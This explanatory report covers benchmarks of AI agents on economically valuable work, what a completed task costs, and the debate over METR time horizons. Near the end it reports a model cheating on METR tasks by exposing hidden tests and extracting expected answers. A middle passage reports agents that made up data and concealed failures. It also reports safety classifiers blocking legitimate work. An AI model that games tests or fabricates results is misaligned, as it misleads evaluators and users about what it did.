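GDPx, released in November 2026, covers fields that its designers consider especially valuable for AI, but it does not give a price for each task. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the most capable models pay off quickly. They therefore consider it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, as OpenAI did for GDPval, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

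SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Agents work in simulated workplaces and attempt each task three times. Every field has equal weight in the overall score.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12.0%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in both, it averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields. Opus 5.5 did best in trading, hardware and chip design; Carbon did best in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering; and Astra did best in materials science and self-improvement.

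The ranking partly depends on safety classifiers, programs that developers add to block requests that look dangerous. These sometimes block legitimate work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task counts as a failure even if the model could have done it. Kan and colleagues say that this lowers the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in particular, and they also publish a ranking without the three fields. In that ranking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the top places, and Meta's are well behind. In the full ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder Full is fourth with 9.0%, and Kan and colleagues call it the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin.

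Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. A security company buying a model should count the refusals, because it can't use a model for work the model refuses to do. A researcher studying what the models can do should exclude them. But with those three fields removed and two others near zero, only six fields are left to separate the models.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells research on the AI industry. It built the tasks with 14 companies that supply training data, and a hard, widely quoted benchmark could help them sell their products. A developer that has bought similar tasks from one of these companies may also have an advantage, because its model has been trained on more tasks of this kind. These possibilities don't show that the scores are wrong, but they are good reasons to want an independent replication.

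### Why do models do so much worse on whole projects?

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the RLI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks at a high effort setting, but passed only 2.5% of RLI projects at medium effort. The difference in effort is very unlikely to explain the gap, since even the best model passed only about 4% of RLI projects.

Missing context does not explain this gap, because both benchmarks supply all the information the agent needs, but it may well explain why agents struggle in real companies. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business, and kept the vague requests and unstated requirements. The best agent scored 64 out of 100. Scores by field ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. The study did not test the same tasks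 with the missing details filled in, so it doesn't show how much the vagueness lowered scores.

There is better evidence that file formats matter. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while RLI projects often need 3D models, animations or edited video. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check such work properly or repair their mistakes. The software made this worse, because the agents used Linux computers, which do not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, and had to use less capable substitutes. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same model scored 14.41 on office tasks when it edited the files with code, but only 0.78 when it had to use the mouse and keyboard.

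A third explanation is that long projects involve more steps, so errors have more chances to accumulate. The evidence is mixed. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, scores fell on tasks that took people longer, and they fell more steeply for the models than for people. On the RLI, however, the newer models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that the models still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Perhaps length helps predict difficulty for the models within one kind of work but is a poor guide across different kinds, though nobody has tested this directly.

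All-or-nothing scoring also makes a large difference. On the latest version of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit but passed only 45.9% of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models earned 65% of the available points on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Even newer models later fell short of the institute's standard for an employee. An agent can meet most requirements and still fail most projects. For example, if a project has 20 essential requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. With 50 requirements, the figure is 8%.

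But GDPval also scores each result as a win, tie or loss, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The RLI is slightly more lenient in one respect, because work that is a little worse than the freelancer's can still pass. Another reason may be that larger projects contain more parts that can ruin the result. A client who ordered five animations won't accept four, whereas a GDPval grader may still prefer a report with one mistake to a human report that is dull throughout.

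### Defective tasks

A model can also fail because the task is broken. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that human reviewers had screened in 2024. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer would score only about 84% if no correct solution could pass their tests.

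The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. This raises scores, while the faulty tests lower them, so the two errors may partly cancel out without making the result more reliable. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

Broken tasks matter most when scores are high, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures, but wrongly accepted work is the bigger problem when scores are low. At the RLI's launch, Manus failed 234 projects and passed six. If evaluators had wrongly accepted just 2% of the failures, they would have added about five successes and nearly doubled its score, so it was important for the team to check every success again.

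GDPx has a different problem, which is that its zeros in finance and law could come from either hard tasks or faulty ones. Kan and colleagues attribute them to difficulty. They criticise popular benchmarks for including unfair tasks, and say that they worked with specialists so that their own would be "hard for the right reasons". But a model also scores zero if the instructions are contradictory or the scoring program has a fault. To rule this out, independent experts would have to solve the same tasks in the same simulated workplaces.

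Outside reviewers often lack the information to judge a benchmark. In October 2026 Epoch AI verified one benchmark, rated three as flawed and could not reach a verdict on four others, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI also rates the RLI "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page. The RLI's designers keep 230 of the 240 projects private to prevent models from training on them, which also makes the benchmark harder to inspect.

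### Do these tasks represent the economy?

Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, price and deliverable. This makes the work easy to test but also unusual. A company can outsource a logo to a stranger much more easily than a decision about which products to drop. Freelance projects may therefore be easier to hand over to AI than most office work, even if the models still fail at most of them.

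The RLI is not a random sample of freelance work. Its average completion time matches that of a sample of Upwork jobs, but it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Its designers left out work that involves teams, conversations with clients or results that take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding content writing lowers the score, while excluding client conversations probably raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

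Researchers at OpenAI and Upwork found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours (OpenAI, *Work at the Frontier*). A fixed set of older projects still allows fair comparisons between models, but it gradually becomes less representative of what clients buy.

GDPx isn't meant to represent the whole economy. Its fields may be good predictors of where AI companies will find their best customers, although SemiAnalysis' claim about the first trillion dollars is a forecast. But the overall score is a poor guide to revenue, because materials science counts as much as software engineering regardless of how much customers spend on each. The designers also looked for tasks that current models rarely solve, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 can do 12% of the work in these fields. It may be able to do a much higher share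 of the routine work.

Benchmarks as a group have a similar bias. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, which found that they concentrate on programming and poorly match the occupations where most human labour and economic value lie. To estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do, researchers would need to draw tasks at random from real jobs, including tasks that are easy or can't be measured, and weight them by hours or wages. The RLI, OmegaUse-OfficeVal and GDPx do not do this. Brand and Burnham still expect AI that scores higher on the RLI and GDPval to be more useful, but mainly as an assistant for separate tasks. They think people would still plan the work, hand it out and check the results even if AI scored nearly perfectly.

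## What does a completed task cost?

The price of one attempt at a task is easy to calculate from a token count and a price list. The price of a usable result is harder to estimate because it also depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it costs to check the result.

### The price of one attempt

For a model that charges by the token, one attempt costs

cost = new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price + tool charges.

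Cached tokens are tokens the model has already processed, and they are charged at a discount. Tool charges are fees for services such as web search. A user who runs the task several times and keeps the best answer pays for every run.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google both bill reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes before its answer, at the output price. OpenAI includes them in its output count, while Google lists them separately. An estimate that counts only the visible answer can therefore be far too low. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which tests models mainly on finding relevant texts, reasoning tokens made up 28% to 81% of the reasoning models' cost.

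An agent's largest expense is often text that the model has already read. The fifty-step agent in the first section read the same amount at every step, but a real agent's history grows. Suppose that an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents. At each of 50 steps it writes 1,000 tokens and receives 4,000 from its tools, all of which it reads again at every later step. In total it reads 7.1 million tokens and writes 50,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices ($8 and $40 per million), this would cost $59. But only 265,000 of the input tokens are new. If the rest get a 90% discount, as they do with GPT-6 Astra, the cost falls to $9.61, of which cached text still makes up 57%. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of what agents spend and achieve, cites a similar share, about 59.5%, from an analysis of agent runs. It also notes that repeated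 runs of the same task can differ widely in cost, because an agent sometimes takes a long detour or has to repair its own mistakes, so a single run is a poor basis for a budget.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. *OpenRUA* (2026) compares models that control a simulated robot, and the cost per success ranged from $11.2 to $93.3 among three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three but not the lowest cost per success. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as Opus but needs fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

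More reasoning can save money. In *OpenRUA*, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort increased its median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn but cut the average cost of an episode from $11.8 to $10.0, presumably because it needed fewer turns. But on the text-search tasks, four of six models did as well or better with 54% to 96% fewer generated tokens. A full run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive reasoning model on those tasks, cost $154.14, while a small specialised program came within 0.4 points of its score for 11 cents.

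The harness also affects success and cost. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), another study of robot control, compares a basic harness with one that gives the model more assistance. The assistance made the weaker models more successful and cheaper, but it made the stronger ones less successful at about the same cost. The study reports token counts and the number of model calls alongside dollars, so readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

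### From an attempt to an accepted result

Let c be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the probability that the result is good enough. The buyer pays c + v for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is back at the start. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the expected cost E of one accepted result satisfies

E = c + v + (1 − p) × E,

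and therefore

E = (c + v) / p.

GDPval's formula for repeated tries approaches the same value when the professional retries without limit. The buyer pays for checking every attempt, including failed ones, so at a 10% success rate, a $5 check adds an average of $50 to the cost of each accepted result.

*EnactToM* (2026) gives a real example, in which an AI system writes test tasks for other models. Generating a candidate task cost $0.74, but the filters kept only about one in 13, so the cost per accepted task was $9.70. Software did most of the checking, which a person usually has to do in professional work.

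GDPx shows how far apart the two costs can be. Kan and colleagues publish an average cost per task next to each score on the GDPx website. The table shows this cost divided by the score, first without checking and then with a $60 check.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per success, no checking | Cost per success, $60 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 | $428 | $928 |
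| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 | $700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 | $1,187 |

Without checking, a success from Carbon costs about a third as much as one from Opus 5.5. With the $60 check, it costs three-quarters as much. If a check cost more than about $332, Opus 5.5 would be cheaper per success, because its higher success rate would save more on checking than Carbon saves on tokens. Astra costs more per task than Opus 5.5 and has a lower score, so its successes would cost more whatever the price of a check.

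These figures are only illustrative. Some GDPx fields give partial credit, so a score of 12% isn't a 12% chance of a usable result. Two half-finished chip designs may earn as many points as one finished design, but the customer can't use either. The averages also include finance and law, where scores are near zero and none of the amounts in the table would buy a result. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in both and cost the same in every field, a success in the other nine would cost about $350, before the cost of checking the work. Tasks that a safety classifier blocks also distort the figures, because they lower the score and, if they end early, may lower the average cost too.

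The division also works only if somebody can recognise a failure. GDPx has a scoring program for this, but a customer with a new problem does not. Suppose a model succeeds 12% of the time, and a reviewer accepts every good result and one in ten of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, the reviewer accepts 12 good results and about nine bad ones, so roughly 42% of the accepted work is wrong. The cost per accepted result is then too low, because it leaves out what the buyer will later pay for the mistakes.

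### Does trying again help?

When a model tries every task in a batch once, total spending divided by the number of successes is the average cost per completed task, whether or not the attempts are independent. For a customer who needs one particular task done, this figure can be far too low because, as in GDPval, the model may be unable to do some tasks however often it tries.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested second attempts on 322 simple, clearly defined Upwork jobs with a fixed price. Experts wrote five to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as completed only if the model's work met all the critical and important ones. After a failure, an expert explained what was wrong and the model tried again.

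Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs at the first attempt, but only 23.3% of the failed jobs it retried, even with the expert's explanation. If attempts were independent, the second rate would also be about 39.8% without any help. GPT-5 completed 19.6% at the first attempt and 19.0% of those it retried. For GPT-5, the benefit of the explanations may roughly have offset the greater difficulty of the remaining jobs. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the models never retried a job without an explanation.

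Yi and colleagues estimate that even unlimited retries would raise the share of jobs completed to only about 57%. This figure is little better than a guess, because they fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to three data points, all from one model. They warn that small errors in the data could change the result a great deal. Still, a buyer should set a limit on attempts before starting and hand the task to a person if the model reaches it.

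### AI, AI with help, or a person

Yi and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when to bring in a person. If a successful result is worth V, and a way of working succeeds with probability s and costs c, its expected net value is

s × V − c.

The buyer chooses whichever option has the highest value: AI alone, AI with human help, or a person alone. A more reliable option H costs more than a less reliable option L, so it pays only on tasks of sufficient value. The two are equally good when

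V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L).

Below V* the cheaper option is better, and above it the more reliable one is.

Claude Sonnet 4's success rates are 39.8% alone and 51.2% with human help. The other figures in this example are invented. A job costs $1 with AI alone, $11 with AI and human help, and $60 with a person alone, who succeeds 95% of the time. Human help pays for itself once the job is worth $10 / 0.114, or about $88. A person alone becomes the best choice at $49 / 0.438, or about $112. The best choice is therefore AI alone for a $50 job, AI with help for a $100 job, and a person alone for a $200 job.

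Help can be too expensive to be worth buying for a job of any value. If the assisted option cost $21 instead of $11, AI alone would be the best choice for jobs worth up to about $107, and a person working alone would be best above that. The three ranges in *UpBench* therefore exist only when help is cheap relative to the reliability it adds.

Under the rule, a failure has no value but does no damage. If each failure also does $20 of damage, both thresholds in the first example fall by $20, to about $68 and $92, because avoiding a failure is worth $20 more. Yi and colleagues call their economic model illustrative and say that it omits some practical obstacles and adjustments for risk. Their agents were also very basic and had no web access, so the success rates probably understate what a well-equipped agent could do even in 2025.

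### People and agents on the same tasks in 2025

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in cost directly. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agents. The tasks included predicting share prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The freelancers cost an average of $24.79 per task, while the agents' averages were $0.94 and $2.39, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. The agents were also at least 88% faster.

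But the agents did worse work, and they sometimes hid it. Some made up data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file the user had supplied and looked for a different one instead. These agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so their prices and error rates aren't a guide to current systems.

In GDPval, reviewing a result cost about 24% as much as having a professional do the task. At that ratio, the $2.39 agent would save money only if at least a third of its results were acceptable. Invented data probably raises the ratio, because the reviewer has to trace every figure to its source. The freelancers who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because of extra checking and debugging.

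### Are completed tasks getting cheaper?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Researchers usually estimate such a fall by choosing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from a ninefold to a 900-fold fall per year, depending on the score chosen.

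A price per token is not a price per task, because newer models often use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time. They then fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark run) = a + b × logit(score) + g × time,

where the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and g gives the change in cost over time at a constant score. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score for these models fell by a factor of five to ten per year. For all models together the fall was smaller by a factor of almost two. The estimates rest on 93 models for GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on only 19 for SWE-bench Verified.

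Over the same period, the cost of running the frontier models on these benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold per year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost per run constant, so part of the improvement in scores came from higher spending.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published another estimate, that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 per year. As Zhu explains, the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given performance across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it covers the cost of a task and not only the price of its tokens.

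Zhu's own index is closer to what a statistical office would publish. It links 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimates the change in price per token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% per year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that simply tracks the price of each existing model fell by only 7%. Sellers rarely cut those prices much, and most of the improvement comes from new models that do more at similar prices.

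The result depends on the capability scale. Other ways of handling errors in the scale, or leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, give central estimates between 29% and 59%. The result also depends on the months chosen. Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, when the index first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

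Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task has fallen. One series, starting in April 2025, rises by about 36% per year. Another, starting in September 2025, rises at a rate that would more than double the price in a year, and a third, starting in March 2026, falls by about 38% per year. The series use different estimation windows, and all three margins of error include the possibility of no change. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

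| Estimate | Period | What happened to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: per token, at equal performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | Fell more than tenfold in total |
| Epoch AI: cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | Fell 13-fold per year |
| Gundlach and colleagues: benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Fell 5- to 10-fold per year |
| Gundlach and colleagues: benchmark run with a frontier model | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rose 3- to 18-fold per year |
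| Zhu: per token, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Fell about 40% per year |
| Zhu: per completed task | Three periods ending in July 2026 | No clear direction |

Most of these findings are compatible. Suppose last year's best model solved 50% of a set of tasks at $10 per attempt. This year a small model also solves 50%, at $1.50 per attempt, while the new best model solves 80% at $40. Excluding the cost of checking the results, each success cost $20 last year and now costs $3 with the small model or $50 with the best one. A company satisfied with last year's quality pays much less, while a company that always buys the best model pays more and can do tasks that no model could do before.

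The gap between Zhu's 40% and the five- to 13-fold annual falls (80% to 92%) is harder to explain. Zhu's index weights all listings equally instead of following the cheapest, leaves out changes in the number of tokens per task, and includes the months of 2026 when prices were flat. But even the lowest price among models of above-median capability fell by only about 37% per year in Zhu's data. Differences in token use and the periods covered may explain the gap, though nobody has shown this by running both methods on the same data. These estimates don't settle the separate dispute over whether agents' hourly costs rise on long tasks.

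### List prices and providers' costs

All these calculations use companies' posted prices, but many customers pay less. Zhu points out that discounts for large contracts are mostly secret and that a model can have several prices at once. One model in the sample had three at its release: the developer's introductory offer, the developer's price as listed by an outside tracker, and resellers' prices. If discounts have grown, customers' costs have fallen faster than the index.

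A posted price also differs from what the provider spends on chips, electricity and staff. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or charge far more than the cost of inference to recover what it spent on training. To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms. They also found that prices dropped suddenly among models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond, but not among open-weight models, and they suspect that competition caused the drop. Such a cut saves customers money, but the provider still needs as many chips and as much electricity as before. If OpenAI halved Astra's token prices, Astra's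 cost per success on GDPx before checking would fall from $562 to about $281, even if the model and hardware stayed the same.

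## Do AI agents cost more relative to people as tasks get longer?

If a person does the work, an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. An AI agent's costs rise less regularly with the length of the task, because on a longer task it rereads a longer history and has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suspects that as agents take on longer tasks, they are becoming more expensive relative to people. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, disagrees. The dispute is about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

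### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

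An agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) described the next step in a March post on its modelling choices. It fits a logistic curve of the success rate against the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes.

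The horizon measures human time, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people it times come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project might need much less than eight hours for an "eight-hour" task. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

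### From minutes to a working week

The table combines horizons from METR's (2026) January update with later results for two Anthropic models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the result for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder. The first five values predate a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

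| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | |

METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

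Earlier estimates of the doubling time were about seven months for the period since 2019 and, in METR's January update, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the previous set of tasks, the estimate since 2024 was 109 days, so the choice of tasks can considerably change how fast progress appears to be.

### How reliable are the horizons?

The estimates are weakest for long tasks. In January the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The Decoder points out that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or longer. METR called horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The November version has longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

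Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. METR also averages only people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that including the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. No variation in this reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so the trend seems much more reliable than any single horizon.

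Even a reliable doubling is hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take people two minutes, but that longer tasks do get more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

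For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depends mainly on how evaluators treat cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains for the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. With the horizon this uncertain, a cost per human hour is hardly meaningful for this model.

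### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much of the growth in horizons came from higher spending. He defines an agent's hourly cost as

hourly cost = cost of a task at the 50% horizon / length of that task in human hours.

If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $30 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord compares this to Formula 1, where the cars demonstrate what is possible but are not practical.

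METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it lets agents run until more spending stops helping, and sometimes long after that. Its total spending therefore can't show whether agents cost more relative to people as tasks get longer. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that shows how each agent's horizon grows with spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The curve for people is close to such a line, but the agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

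For each agent, Ord finds the point on the curve with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the "sweet spot". There, 1% more spending makes the horizon 1% longer. Below the sweet spot the gain is more than 1%, and above it less. (On an S-shaped curve, diminishing marginal returns set in before the sweet spot, not exactly at it as Ord says. By the sweet spot, the return on the next dollar has fallen to the average return so far.) Ord's "saturation point" comes later, where 10% more spending makes the horizon only 1% longer. He admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

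People cost at best $120 an hour in Ord's analysis. At the task lengths where their hourly cost is lowest, the agents range from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near their limits, the cost rises to $13 an hour for Grok 4, at the start of its final plateau, and $350 for o3, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The shorter task costs about $10 in total and the longer one $240, or about 25 times as much for 2.7 times the length. Half of the attempts at the horizon fail, so an hour's worth of completed work from o3 would cost about $700, not counting the cost of checking it.

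Among these models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that unsustainable growth in inference spending has driven part of METR's trend. If he is right, practical use will fall further behind the trend, because agents will be too expensive when they first reach a given horizon.

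Ord calls the correlation at the sweet spots weak, and it comes from only a few models. He also doubts the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, which were the most expensive. METR seems to have estimated their costs from those of the older o1, so the true costs may be several times lower. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller.

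Some of Ord's figures also fit his conclusion poorly. METR's horizons at the time were similar for o3 (94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes), but o3 cost 100 times as much per hour at its sweet spot. GPT-5, released four months after o3, cost $240 on a two-hour task, while o3 cost about $525 on a 1.5-hour task. The horizon therefore grew from o3 to GPT-5 while the hourly cost fell. Ord says it would be ideal to plot hourly cost against release date, which would test his claim more directly.

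### Redwood's cost ratio

Redwood Research compares the agent's cost with what a person would cost for the same task:

cost ratio = agent's cost / (hourly wage × human hours).

At a constant wage, this ratio is Ord's hourly cost divided by the wage, so the two measures rise and fall together. Redwood finds that the ratio at each model's horizon has not risen.

Total spending can still increase greatly. Suppose last year's best agent had a one-hour horizon and spent $30 on a one-hour task for which a person would charge $120, a ratio of 25%. This year's best agent has an eight-hour horizon and spends $120 on an eight-hour task for which a person would charge $960, a ratio of 12.5%. The cost per attempt has quadrupled, but the ratio has halved. The ratio would have risen only if the new agent had spent more than $240. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so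 the cost per attempt can also grow about tenfold in that time before agents become more expensive relative to people.

Redwood also finds that, among the tasks agents complete, longer ones don't have higher cost ratios. This is good evidence against the idea that long tasks are inherently expensive for agents, but the comparison leaves out failures. An agent that gets lost on a long task may spend more than one that succeeds, and the customer pays for both.

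Redwood's most direct evidence against Ord is that horizons still double about every three months when agents may spend at most 1/32 of the human cost. At $120 an hour, this limit is $3.75 per human hour, or $30 for an eight-hour task. If rising relative spending had produced much of the trend, horizons should double more slowly under the limit, but three months is almost the same as METR's doubling time of 89 days. Agents under the limit may still have shorter horizons than agents with larger budgets. But if both horizons double at the same rate, the limited agents stay a constant number of months behind, whereas Ord expects the delay to grow.

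One result from the previous section supports Ord's view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year until November 2025. The questions stayed the same, so the cost of having people answer them presumably did too. The best models therefore became more expensive relative to people on these tests. But reasoning models arrived during this period and may have caused a one-time jump.

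### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR's time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend. In July, METR (2026) proposed a second measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better below that budget, and the person does better above it.

METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work and costs roughly $2,500. It then ran agents on their own, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending about $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, according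 to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have achieved about 4%.

The expenditure horizons were zero for the older models and in the thousands of dollars for the newer ones, up to about $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness would make them cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speedup. This supports Ord's picture of curves that flatten as spending rises, but the increase in horizons from older to newer models doesn't support his claim about the trend. METR did not test Claude Fable 5 or any later model.

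The human estimate is rough, and METR tested only one problem. The agents also worked without human help, which is not how most researchers use them.

### Failure rates and retries

Agents can also become more expensive relative to people because they fail more often on long tasks. Halving the success rate doubles the expected cost per accepted result, so a good estimate of how the success rate falls with task length is as important as the price of an attempt.

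Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a very simple model. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of failing. The success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

p = (1/2)^(t / T),

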